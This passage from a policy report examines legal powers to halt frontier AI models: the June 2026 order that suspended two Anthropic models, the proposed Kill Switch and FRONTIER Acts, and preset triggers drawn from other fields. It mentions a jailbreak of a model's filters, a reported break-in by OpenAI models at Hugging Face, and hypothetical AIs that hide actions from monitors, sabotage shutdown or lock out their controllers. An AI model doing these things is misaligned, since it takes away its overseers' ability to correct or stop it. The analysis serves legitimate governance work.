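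The last two gaps could distort officials' judgement about who was responsible for an attack. If they blamed China, the president could invoke the threat of war and the foreign source of the danger, but the president would have weaker powers if they blamed a rogue AI made in California. An official who was unsure but wanted to act quickly would therefore have a reason to blame China.

Export controls are the quickest of the four to use. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or a hearing. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the controls govern only who may receive a technology, so a developer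 that could reliably exclude foreigners could keep running it for everyone else. A letter to the developer also would not stop a copy that had already escaped.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the controls cover a model that people use over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis for the June order plausible but notes that such a model's weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

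### Britain's broader law

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 avoids most of these gaps by defining an emergency by its harm, regardless of whether a foreign state, a criminal or an AI is responsible. Ministers can use it when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. The need must also be urgent, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it.

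Emergency regulations under the Act can do nearly anything that an Act of Parliament could, which presumably includes ordering a data centre to switch off its machines and generators. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

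The emergency powers in the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 are a much better fit for an unforeseen attack, but ministers did not use them even during the 2020 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly they could draft workable regulations about AI. The regulations also don't apply to computers abroad, where most of the largest AI systems run. Breaking them carries at most three months in prison, which may not deter a company that stands to lose billions by complying.

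### How two Anthropic models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same model, which the company considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations that defend computer systems, and offered Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous requests for hacking help.

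Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around such safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about it on 11 June. Herrera and Nolan report that he brought it up during a call about something else and said he was worried about other companies' models too. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. On the morning of 12 June, senior officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met to discuss the model. They later held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

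Accounts differ on how much time the company had. An administration official said the government had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. Officials also said they had trouble reaching Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false".

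A 90-minute deadline was set at 1 p.m., but the written order did not arrive until 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

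The order affected many people besides the foreigners it named. Hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, according to the British MP Al Carns (Nolan, 2026). French politicians cited the shutdown as a reason for Europe to build its own AI. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for software that called the models automatically. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), which had reviewed Amazon's findings for the White House, was using Mythos 5 and was affected by the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

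On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let about 100 approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, in return for the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, tell officials when it found people misusing its models, and work on standards for later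 ones. Anthropic also promised officials computing power for their own tests and earlier access to some new models.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted by Rozenshtein. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Officials said they were not restricting other companies' models because none was as capable.

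There is a serious argument for this. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the safeguards had failed, hundreds of millions of people might have gained access to the model's dangerous abilities. The government could restore a withdrawn model later, but it could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replies that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had ever refused to fix anything.

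Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, which is more worrying than finding them. But it said that all eight other models it tested, including a small model of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Neither Anthropic nor an expert it approached is neutral, but other researchers could check its claim about rival models.

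Suppose that suspending the models would cost $1 billion and avert half the harm from a $50 billion hacking campaign (both figures are invented). Under the cost-loss rule, the suspension would be worthwhile if the probability of the campaign were above a threshold of 4 percent, and a credible warning from Amazon might well put it there. But if criminals could get nearly the same help from other models, the suspension might avert only 1 percent of the harm. That would raise the threshold to 200 percent, so the suspension would not be worthwhile even if the campaign were certain. Anthropic's best argument is therefore that the order would achieve very little, rather than that an attack was unlikely.

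Officials could have tested that argument by giving Amazon's prompts to a few other models, which should have taken hours rather than weeks. Whether they could safely wait depends partly on a disputed claim about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it, and nobody has published evidence of such access. If the suspicion was well founded, it would explain the hurry and the focus on foreigners, which makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak that American criminals could use just as easily.

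### A decision without a standard

Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He thinks Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch leading models on and off. He does not argue that the government should lack this power.

The order explained how to apply for a licence, but it did not state how dangerous a jailbreak had to be to justify the controls, how strong the evidence had to be, or what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. The company could not have learned the standard from earlier policy either. An executive order issued that same month had explicitly barred mandatory government licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

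Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had skipped a public process that the law may require before the department controls an emerging technology.

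A defender of the order could fairly argue that officials had to act on 12 June because they faced a new danger and could not wait for Congress to write a standard. That argument is weaker for the next 18 days, when the Commerce Department could have published its reasons, or at least the conditions for ending the controls. There was no stand-down rule, which would have fixed in advance how the action would end, so Anthropic had to negotiate with the same officials who had imposed the order.

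The lack of a standard matters more because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the export order was connected to that dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and outsiders had no stated test for checking whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

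Anthropic agrees with much of the government's position in principle. On the night of the order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a standard might have helped on 12 June, though companies that sell AI would have an interest in setting a high threshold for action.

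### Why the order was not simply a false alarm

The warning behind the June order concerned a real weakness that someone might exploit. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's technique worked and changed its filters to block it. The government reversed the order and nobody has reported an attack using the weakness, but those facts alone don't make the order a false alarm. The dispute is about whether the weakness was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing the models.

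The absence of an attack does not settle that dispute, because Fable 5 was available for only about three days before the shutdown and any campaign the order prevented would have left no trace. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added a filter and made several promises, so lifting them was not an admission of error. Officials may have come to regret the order and welcomed those promises as a way to retreat without saying so, but no one can tell from the public record whether they did.

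The order looks like an overreaction on the published evidence, mainly because weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Secret evidence of Chinese access could reverse that judgement. If evidence showed that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, the order would be an abuse of power, which more accurate warnings would not have prevented.

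## Proposed emergency powers over AI systems

Six weeks after the June 2026 export order, members of Congress introduced two bills on the same day that would let officials issue emergency orders to AI companies. In October, Politico published a third proposal, which Anthropic had written and was privately showing to lawmakers. All three would mainly make a company stop its own model, and none would authorise a regional grid cut or mass sheltering. A proposed amendment in Britain goes further in one respect by letting the government shut down data centres.

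### Where the proposals stand

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. In November, House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post, which he takes up in January.

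The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a much larger bill that also deals with audits, incident reports and state laws. It has three sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It also went to committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor pressed for a committee session in September and for new wording prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. Another sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month, so the July text described here may change.

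Anthropic's proposal is a discussion draft, and the company has promised to rewrite part of it.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the government's request |
| What they must find | A "covered incident" has occurred | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm |
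| What they may order | Suspending accounts, cutting off users, stopping the model | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | Blocking a model's release or use |
| How long it lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit reported |
| Who reviews it | The same Secretary, then an appeals court | A hearing under the Secretary, then a district court | The judge, before the order |

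### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from its passage to write rules requiring large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. The rules would cover a company if it offers others a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and it earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year.

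The Secretary could then order a company to use the switch after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
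- The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Despite the past tense, officials would not have to wait for a disaster, because only the first kind of incident requires any harm. The others could be trivial. A coding assistant that skipped a safety check and hid this from the software monitoring it would have concealed an action, even if it did no harm. The bill gives critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings as examples of where loss of control might happen, but it doesn't limit the definition to them. A Secretary who wanted a pretext for acting against a large AI company could probably find one in the company's logs.

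The Secretary would have no power to act before an incident, even if tests showed that a model could design a pathogen or an intelligence agency learned that terrorists were about to use it. The bill uses the words "credible risk" in a passage about the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, but it does not make such a risk a ground for an emergency order.

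The bill states no standard of proof, so it is unclear whether a Secretary who thought it 30 percent likely that a model had sabotaged a shutdown would be entitled to "determine" that it had. A court would probably ask only whether the decision was reasonable, which would leave the Secretary considerable discretion.

An order applies while the company contests it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to say what would end it.

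A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company earning the minimum $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but one earning $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, could pay the fine for some time. An exception covers a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might pay nothing if it repaired the switch in that time.

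Lieu told Reuters that the bill addressed "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it fits that case badly. The draft exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

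The exemption has a good purpose, because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding things, and they would do less of this if each success counted as an emergency. The Secretary could argue that the exemption ends when a model escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". That seems a sensible reading, though the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The gap for unreleased models is harder to close through interpretation, and it matters because a developer's newest and most capable model is usually unreleased.

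### The FRONTIER Act's two-stage orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that its developer is still training or using only internally, even if no incident has occurred. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last condition covers almost any attack by an escaped AI, so officials would not have to know its method.

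The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to, because the definition requires the risk to be present or impending but not the harm. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk today. A court might object that Congress must have meant the word to add something. Like the Kill Switch Act, the text does not specify a probability.

The Secretary would act in two stages. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order needs only a "preliminary determination" and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and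 show that "adequate evidence" supports it, but the Secretary may choose the hearing officer.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot repeat it unless the facts are materially different. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

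Every order, including a provisional one, must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once those criteria are met or the imminent risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days if a developer asks for it to be lifted. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when it had to negotiate the end of an order that gave no reasons.

A company cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary never issues a final order, a court may never review the provisional one. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before a court reviewed it. If those 18 days cost $1 billion, as in the earlier invented example, a full 45 days would cost about $2.5 billion.

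Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the Commerce Department from using another export letter for that purpose, though officials could still cite a different reason, such as espionage.

But the same clause might block a useful defence. Suppose a dangerous model was running in its developer's data centre and the developer refused to stop it. Energy officials apparently could not use the catastrophic risk as grounds for disconnecting the building, even if an existing law would otherwise let them. The Commerce Secretary would have to serve an order on the developer and, if it disobeyed, the attorney general would have to go to court. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations might make court action unnecessary, unless the AI had locked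 its developer out.

The clause also creates a problem for the other bill. It bars any other law from authorizing such restrictions unless that law expressly refers to section 8, which the Kill Switch Act does not. The Homeland Security Secretary could argue that an order responded to a past incident rather than an imminent risk, but the main reason to stop a model after an incident is what it might do next. Congress would therefore need to reconcile the bills before passing both.

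### Anthropic's draft and the British amendment

Anthropic's draft bill has almost the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the threshold is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would let a federal judge, rather than an agency, halt a model, as BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) notes.

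Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it. That might be quick enough for a model awaiting release but would be very slow for one already copying itself.

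Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is plausible if the draft would replace existing powers, because the Commerce Department can currently send an export letter in an afternoon. But an unwilling company would find a judge's order harder to resist than a letter with a disputed legal basis.

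Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. The company had an interest in making shutdowns harder to order because it had just been through one, though that doesn't make its argument for a judge wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

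The British amendment targets data centres. This would help in a case like the Brown University scenario, where the developer has no control over an agent that another firm has adapted. An order to the data centre could stop the machines no matter who was running the agent, but it would also stop every other tenant's work.

Using a standing power would be quicker than drafting regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act during a crisis, and Parliament could debate the power's limits in advance. Like the Act, the power would not apply to computers abroad.

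### Waiting for harm or acting on a forecast

Deaths and damage are relatively easy to verify, so a trigger that requires them produces few false alarms and is hard to abuse. But the order may come too late to do much good.

Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending a company's leading model would cost $1 billion and that an attack by the model would do $100 billion of damage. Ordering the suspension on the basis of a forecast would prevent half the damage, while ordering it after the first ten deaths would prevent a tenth. If the chance of an attack is 5 percent, the early order prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage, for an expected net benefit of $1.5 billion. The late order is issued only if there is an attack, in which case it prevents $10 billion of damage and costs $1 billion. Its expected net benefit is therefore 5 percent of $9 billion, or $450 million.

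With these figures, acting on the forecast is better when the chance of an attack is above about 2.4 percent. If the attack developed slowly enough that the late order still averted 40 percent of the damage, that threshold would rise to about 9 percent. Waiting for harm is therefore reasonable for a slow fraud but a poor choice for an AI that spreads within hours.

This calculation assumes an honest forecast. Outsiders can confirm that ten people died, but they can hardly check an official's claim that an attack is 5 percent likely. The FRONTIER Act's written finding would help, because other experts could look for mistakes in the reasoning. However, a provisional order can come before the finding, and the Secretary could redact the published version for security reasons.

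The Kill Switch Act's triggers for concealment and resisting shutdown are a compromise between the two. Both behaviours can occur before anyone is hurt, and investigators can look for evidence of them in logs. The triggers would be much better if the Secretary also had to find that the behaviour created a credible risk of serious harm, which would exclude the coding assistant that skipped a check. None of the three American proposals combines a past incident with a forecast in this way.

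The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. As *Congress moves at tech pace* puts it, the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Developers would have to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. An emergency order, however, requires the prospect of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Suppose a suspension would cost $10 million and avert half the damage from a $200 million attack. It would be worth ordering if the chance of an attack were above 10 percent, but section 8 would not give the Secretary the power to do so.

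Emergency powers are of little use to officials who learn of an emergency weeks after it begins, and the Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they might be investigating the same break-in. Under such a rule, a company in OpenAI's position could have waited until 4 August to tell the government, more than three weeks after the break-in began.

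### A judge before the order or after it

A judge who must approve an order in advance can prevent a mistaken or malicious shutdown. This might add only hours of delay for a temporary order like the one in the Coreflood case, but it could add days or weeks if the judge had to hear the company and technical experts from both sides.

Advance approval also depends on the judge's ability to assess the evidence. A judge with no background in AI might defer to the government's experts, and the hearing would then add delay but little protection. Or the judge might be reluctant to shut down a large business before anything had gone wrong. In practice, the government would then have to wait for harm, even if the law allowed it to act on forecasts.

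Reviewing an order after it is issued lets officials act at once, but a company that wins its case may already have lost weeks of business. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor section 8 of the FRONTIER Act offers compensation. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company has a right to ask for reconsideration or court review. A hospital that depended on the model would have to rely on the company to challenge the order, and the company might not do so if it wanted the government's goodwill.

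A compromise would be to let an order take effect immediately but lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Britain similarly limits emergency regulations to seven days unless Parliament approves them. At $1 billion for 18 days, a mistaken three-day order would cost about $170 million, compared with $2.5 billion for a full provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. The judge would also have better evidence than was available on the first day. For stopping a single company's model, this seems preferable to both American bills. The case for it is weaker for a power cut, which could kill people before the judge ruled.

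### The arguments over a government switch

Supporters argue that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model if its developer can't or won't. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation back the Kill Switch Act, and that its sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of people favoured a mandatory off switch. Frazier mentions another poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. These polls show that people are worried and want a switch, but not that they want the Homeland Security Secretary to control it.

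The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the power for political ends. The Next Web notes that the Trump administration, which would hold the power, had called Anthropic "radical left" during their dispute over military use of its models. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. The ruling shows that courts can restrain such conduct, but also that political misuse is a real risk.

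The usual reply is that the government can already shut models down, as it did in June, and that a law would at least add rules. This argument works well for the FRONTIER Act, which would require reasons, time limits and a report to Congress within three days, and would close off other ways of shutting models down. It is much weaker for the Kill Switch Act, which would leave the export letter available and add a second power with very broad triggers. Lieu and Moran could answer much of the objection by adding an expiry date and narrowing the definition of loss of control.

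Foreign governments may also fear misuse. The day before Lieu introduced his bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down concerns that the United States had a "kill switch" over models used around the world. The FRONTIER Act might not reassure those governments, because it would allow orders that applied only to particular categories of people, such as foreigners.

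Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the Kill Switch Act on cybersecurity grounds. A thief or hostile government that gained control of a shutdown mechanism could turn off a model that hospitals and banks relied on. But the bill would not give the government direct control of such a mechanism. Officials would send an order to the company, and its staff would carry it out, much as Anthropic's staff did in June. Companies can already stop their models, so the extra risk is small unless the new rules required a separate mechanism that worked remotely. Attackers could also forge orders, but a company could guard against this by calling the department back on a known number.

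A separate mechanism might still be necessary. The Washington Examiner article describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A switch would have to work without those passwords to be useful, but that independence would give attackers another target. Requiring somebody to be physically present to use the switch would reduce the danger from remote attackers but make it slower to use.

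A shutdown could also harm people who depend on the model, as the June order did. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. An emergency order, however, has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, with no mention of the harm the order itself would do. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders, such as a ban on one risky use, but section 8 does not require the Secretary to choose the least harmful order that would work. Adding a sentence with that requirement to each bill would be an easy improvement.

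Finally, it is unclear how much either bill would cover. In the Brown University scenario, the mid-sized firm running the rogue agent would probably earn too little for the Kill Switch Act to apply. The developer might earn enough, but it could not control the agent. The FRONTIER Act reaches further, because its orders cover modified versions of a model and anyone who knowingly helps the developer deploy them. Orders under either bill could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or an AI had hidden. TechRound's article makes the same point about government powers in general, calling a legal kill switch "a declaration rather than a control" if there are no technical means to enforce it.

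Supporters can fairly reply that an order doesn't have to work against every AI to be useful. Most of the leading American models run on computers that their developers own or rent, and stopping a model there might prevent an escape. For a model that has already escaped, governments would need something closer to the "off-switch" that Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in testimony on openparliament.ca. He meant the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict all advanced AI if politicians choose to. The American bills would provide part of the legal ability in one country.

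## Setting triggers in advance

Officials with the legal power to stop an AI system must still decide when to use that power. They can make part of that decision early by agreeing on a trigger, a stated condition that permits or requires an action once it is met. Few governments have done this for AI. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach among AI companies to escalating a risk. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China has at least put AI security incidents in its national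 emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### What an early agreement gains and loses

Agreeing on triggers in advance allows a faster response. It also reduces bargaining, because nobody yet knows whose data centre will be shut down, and companies may accept a rule that the affected company would fight during a crisis. The same applies between countries. Chatham House argues that international organisations could use ready-made crisis protocols without waiting for states to reach a consensus.

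Agreeing on a trigger in advance also means that the people who approved it share responsibility with the official who acts on it. This should make officials who fear for their careers more willing to act, but it gives careless ones an excuse to ignore signs that the alarm is false.

The main drawback of setting triggers in advance is that they leave less room for judgement. Under a rule that treated any satellite report of five missiles as an attack, Petrov could not have dismissed the false alarm in 1983. Triggers also work poorly against an attack that nobody foresaw, because the signal has to be described beforehand. Describing effects rather than methods helps, since "An AI is acting outside its operator's control" covers more cases than a list of known hacking techniques. Finally, a trigger is hard to keep from an adversary because dozens or hundreds of people need to know it before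 they can use it.

### Four designs

Engineers, seismologists, astronomers and generals have all had to settle in advance when to act on a warning.

| Design | Signal | Threshold | Who decides | Action | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic load shedding in Texas | Frequency of the electric current | 59.3 hertz, with two lower steps | A relay | Disconnecting 5 to 25 percent of demand | Barely used in February 2021 |
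| Nankai Trough alerts in Japan | An earthquake in a defined zone | Magnitude 7 for an advisory, 8 for a warning | Meteorological Agency, then the government | Checking supplies, or evacuating the most exposed people | First advisory in August 2024, with no megaquake after it |
| Asteroid warnings | Telescope observations | 1 percent chance of impact for a warning | Astronomers warn, governments decide | More observation, then planning | 2024 YR4 reached 3.1 percent, then fell almost to zero |
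| Soviet Perimeter system | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | Both, after leaders had switched the system on | Officers in a bunker | Sending the order to launch missiles | Tested but never used |

### Load shedding in Texas

American power grids run on alternating current at 60 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage and can bring down the whole grid. Relays prevent this by disconnecting customers, typically within half a second. In Texas, relays must drop at least 5 percent of demand at 59.3 hertz, 15 percent at 58.9 and 25 percent at 58.5, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid standards.

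ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also had milder steps that people ordered as reserves shrank. When spare capacity fell below 2,300 megawatts, it called on customers who had agreed to use less power in an emergency. Below 1,430 megawatts, it could order utilities to cut off customers' power.

On 15 February 2021, as power stations froze or ran out of gas, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered power cuts of 1,000 megawatts at 1:20 a.m. Generators kept failing, and at 1:51 the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, the level at which many generators would disconnect after nine minutes. It stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds while the operators ordered larger cuts, which reached 10,500 megawatts by 2:00. If the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes, another 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, potentially blacking out the entire ERCOT grid.

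The automatic system did very little that night. The frequency bottomed out at 59.304 hertz, just above the relays' setting, and only a few relays tripped. For more than four minutes, the frequency was low enough to start the generators' countdown but too high for most relays to trip. Each setting was sensible by itself, but together they left a range of frequencies that people had to handle themselves.

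The operators made the right decision, but their plan was inadequate for the cuts that followed, which peaked at 20,000 megawatts and lasted almost three days. Utilities had planned for much smaller cuts and struggled to rotate the outages among neighbourhoods. They had to use circuits reserved for the automatic relays, which weakened that defence against another plunge in frequency. More than 4.5 million people lost power. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

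### From prediction to advisories in Japan

Japan's Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act of 1978 rested on the hope that scientists could predict a great earthquake in the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo. According to an outline on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, if strain gauges detected something abnormal, the head of the Meteorological Agency would report to the prime minister. The prime minister would then hold a cabinet meeting and declare an alert, and ministries, prefectures, railways and hospitals would carry out plans they had already written. The prime minister could order large evacuations, restrict travel and commerce, and mobilise the armed forces, according to The Japan Times' *Earthquake advisories can save lives* (2018).

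No Japanese prime minister ever declared an alert under the earthquake law. Earthquakes devastated Kobe in 1995 and the north-east coast in 2011, but no major earthquake struck Tokai. The law set out a clear chain of command and a drastic action. However, the action depended on a reliable prediction that scientists were never able to make. An AI shutdown law could have the same flaw if it required officials to "determine that an attack is imminent" before acting.

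In 2017 the government switched to alerts that include their uncertainty, and it settled the present rules over the next two years. The rules cover the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off the Pacific coast that includes Tokai, and alerts are issued mainly in response to earthquakes that have already happened. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Preparedness for Nankai Trough Major Earthquakes* reports that of 103 earthquakes of about magnitude 8 in comparable settings worldwide, 7 were followed within a week by a similarly large one in an adjacent area. That 7 percent chance is nearly a hundred times the normal weekly risk, so after a magnitude 8 the government asks people who could not escape a tsunami in time to leave for a week. After a magnitude 7, the chance is only about one in a few hundred, so the government just asks people to check their supplies and escape routes. The more disruptive action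 therefore requires a risk more than ten times higher.

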